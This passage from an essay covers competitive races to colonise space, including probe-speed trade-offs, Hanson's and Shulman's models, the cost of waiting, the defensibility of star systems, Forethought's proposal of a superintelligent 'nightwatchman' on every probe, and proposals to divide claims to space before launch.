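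If both sides wait until their technology stops improving, the side with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same targets with more energy per probe. The weaker side might put its energy into a few very fast probes and take some targets by surprise, but if the stronger side finds out, it can do the same and win those too. Secrecy and an unnoticed early launch therefore help the weaker side most.

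A group that delays its launch can also win if it gathers more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends a probe to a target 200 light years away, which it reaches in 240 years at 83 percent of light speed. If the second group launched immediately, its probe would travel at only 55 percent of light speed and arrive more than a century later. Instead, it settles nearby stars first. Within ten years it has reached everything up to 5.5 light years away, which in his example contains about 2.8 solar systems' worth of resources. It then launches a much faster probe, which with the best timing arrives after 214 years.

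The example assumes that the group can use each new star system at once. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier estimated that a group would need about 40 years before it could use a new system. That delay would push the arrival back to about year 254, and the first group would win the race. Over millions of light years, a 40-year delay would hardly matter. Sandberg also points out that the first group could have settled the nearby stars itself. A head start in the solar system could therefore still decide the outcome by helping a claimant take the nearby stars that supply the energy for longer journeys.

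### Burning the cosmic commons

Each gain in speed takes more energy than the last. Launching a probe at 99.9 percent of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy as launching it at 99 percent, and the ratio rises to about 11 if the probe also has to brake with the best possible rocket. If speed determines who gets a star, people will spend the extra energy, much as the settlers in Oklahoma paid for faster horses.

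In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models probes that land at stars, build up resources there and launch more probes. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights against something moving at a large fraction of light speed. Colonies behave differently, and those that devote fewer resources to speed fall behind. After enough generations in the model, the front of the expansion consists only of colonists who travel at the highest speed they can sustain.

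At that front, on average only one of the probes launched from a star survives to settle another. A colony that could have spread to 100 new stars at a slower pace gives up 99 of them to move faster. This resembles the race between identical settlers, who moved so early that they gained nothing from the land.

Sandberg doubts that much would be lost. In the plan he and Armstrong described, probes fly directly from one solar system to distant galaxies and spread from there, so the race lasts only a few generations and competition has little time to weed out the slower colonists. The resources available to the racers help reconcile the two results. Racers who launch everything from one solar system can waste at most that system's resources, however hard they compete, but if they hop from star to star and use most of each new star's resources on the next hop, the waste grows as they take more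 stars.

Sandberg sees two cases in which even a long-range race could use up a lot of resources. In the first, the route is so dangerous that the sender needs huge numbers of spare probes. In the second, both sides have reached the highest speed a probe can survive. Each extra probe then gives its sender another chance of winning, so both sides may keep launching more.

Hanson also finds in his model that, under several plausible conditions, colonists should wait to launch until growth at home begins to slow. A civilization whose output doubles every year could launch twice as many probes by waiting one more year. An AI boom might therefore delay launches to other stars at first, even as it set off a rush for resources closer to home.

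### Does it pay to carry anything of value?

Colonists who care only about expanding might beat everyone else in a race decided by speed. Carl Shulman discussed this on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), by imagining two civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to spread.

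Shulman answered that the Locusts would have little advantage. The Eudaimonians can send the same kind of probe and put off building their happy societies until the race is over. They only need to add information, which weighs very little. If it added 1 gram to a 1-kilogram probe that would otherwise travel at 99 percent of light speed, the same launch energy would get the probe to a galaxy 2 million light years away about 35 years later. That would still lose a strict race, but 0.1 percent more energy would make up the difference.

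This works best if the race ends after one or two long flights. In Hanson's version, colonists must choose at every star whether to settle or launch again, and those who keep postponing their good society may never build it. The instructions would also have to survive every round of copying, since descendant probes that lost them would become Locusts.

### The price of waiting

The expansion of the universe is slowly carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Even at the speed of light, a traveller who left today could never reach anything now more than about 15.4 billion light years away, by Sandberg's figure. That limit moves inward by about one light year each year, so the volume inside it shrinks annually by 3 parts in 15.4 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the same annual loss. Waiting a thousand years would put one part in 5 million of the volume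 out of reach.

Slow travel reduces a probe's reach far more. A probe launched at half the speed of light that then coasts can reach less than 2 percent of the volume that light can, because the expansion of the universe keeps reducing its effective speed. If it stopped every billion years to refuel and accelerate again, it could reach about 12 percent. Even a civilization with no rivals should therefore be willing to wait many thousands of years for a faster probe.

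Waiting is much riskier when there is a rival. Suppose two equally strong sides would each get half of what they can reach if they left together. If both wait a century, each loses about one part in 50 million. If one waits and the other leaves at once with equally fast probes, the one that waited may lose its whole half. Both sides would therefore lose almost nothing by keeping an agreement to wait, but a side that suspected cheating would have a strong reason to launch.

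### Could anyone hold a star system?

All of this assumes that whoever arrives first can stay. Sandberg assumes it outright, arguing that a civilization able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. The invader would spend resources on the journey and gain nothing, so it would have no reason to come. Hanson's model leaves out differences in the resources needed for defence.

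The threat to destroy everything would deter only an attacker who wants the resources. Sandberg concedes that an invader with other goals might attack anyway, and one such goal could be to remove a future rival. The defenders might also prefer surrendering to destroying their home.

Attackers would have some advantages too. One kilogram at 99 percent of light speed carries the energy of a 130-megaton bomb, more than twice the largest nuclear weapon anyone has tested. If it came from 10 light years away, the light from its launch would arrive only 37 days before it did. A planet can't move out of the way. Millions of separate habitats and collectors around a star would be much harder to destroy, so an old, spread-out settlement may be fairly safe. A probe that has just landed has almost nothing to defend itself with, so a rival that lands a month later might still take the system.

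Nobody has evidence that would settle whether settlements would be easy to capture, since that depends on weapons and defences that don't exist. If settlements are easy to capture, the race should be less intense, as it is when title to land is insecure, but the resources saved might go into weapons.

### A guard on every probe

Even with secure borders, one star system could harm all the others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) describes three such harms. A colony might waste resources in a race for more. It might create suffering on an enormous scale, and strong defences would keep outsiders from stopping it. Or it might find a way to destroy the universe, for example by setting off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought cites Binder's estimate of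 about a 25 percent chance that someone could ever trigger this deliberately.

Punishment would not work over such distances, since neighbouring galaxies might not hear of a crime for millions of years. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", to enforce a short universal code and otherwise let colonists govern themselves. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property.

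The nightwatchman would have to stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony to do its job. It would watch large industrial sites and any new AI systems, and stop a probe from leaving unless it carried another nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against racing. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and accept changes to the code from an agreed authority, at least while messages could reach it.

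Forethought raises serious objections to its own plan:

- A bad code might last forever. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around it.
- A single flaw in identical nightwatchmen could endanger every colony. Using many designs limits that danger but makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.
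- Some people would lose privacy and freedom that they value for their own sake. The guards might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but they could then no longer prevent suffering.

To illustrate the second objection, suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony is in danger. With 100 designs, that risk almost disappears, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one design is flawed. Using 100 designs is much better if the flaw makes a colony waste its own resources, but much worse if it causes vacuum decay, because one failure is enough to endanger every colony.

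Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures, across all settlements and all time, to be well below one. With 10 billion settled systems, each nightwatchman's lifetime chance of failure would have to be well below one in 10 billion. No software of comparable complexity is nearly that reliable today. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

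The rule would also have to be in force before the first capable probe left. If an unguarded probe set out at 99.9 percent of light speed, a pursuer that left a year later would need 1,000 years to catch it, even at light speed. The hardest part of the plan is therefore political and would take place on Earth, where every country or company able to launch would have to accept the rule. They could at least watch one another's launch sites from close by. Hanson (2008) similarly argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

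### Dividing the stars before anyone leaves

Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. That scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI 2040 team moved its plans for space out of the main text because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

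The supplement proposes giving everyone a claim to part of space, which they could later sell, so nobody would gain a star by getting there first. But a claim to a distant galaxy is worth little if whoever arrives can ignore it, so the supplement also suggests nightwatchmen to stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others. It says that even basic prohibitions need work. Readers' comments on *AI 2040* quote its remark that defining torture and slavery precisely might take "non-trivial reflection" by a superintelligence.

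*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that if people can sell their claims, those who are rich when advanced AI arrives will permanently own most of the universe. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received shares in state companies and often sold them cheaply, and a few people soon took control. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell. The critique proposes banning sales altogether, which would also prevent trades that benefit both sides.

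The rules for dividing space could set off a race. According to the supplement, if people expect shares to reflect bargaining power, they will compete for power during the intelligence explosion, when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks. Giving everyone an equal share avoids this, but a reader of the critique pointed out that people might then copy themselves to collect more, as applicants to the land lotteries could try to register twice.

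Releasing the claims slowly would make any one race less valuable. The supplement considers distributing 10 percent of the resources at first, another 10 percent after a century and another after a millennium. The critic suggests allocating by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light years and adding each further shell later. Both schemes would leave time to correct mistakes, and the physical loss from the delay would be tiny, at one part in 5 billion a year. But they would work only if nobody could send a probe to the unallocated stars in the meantime.
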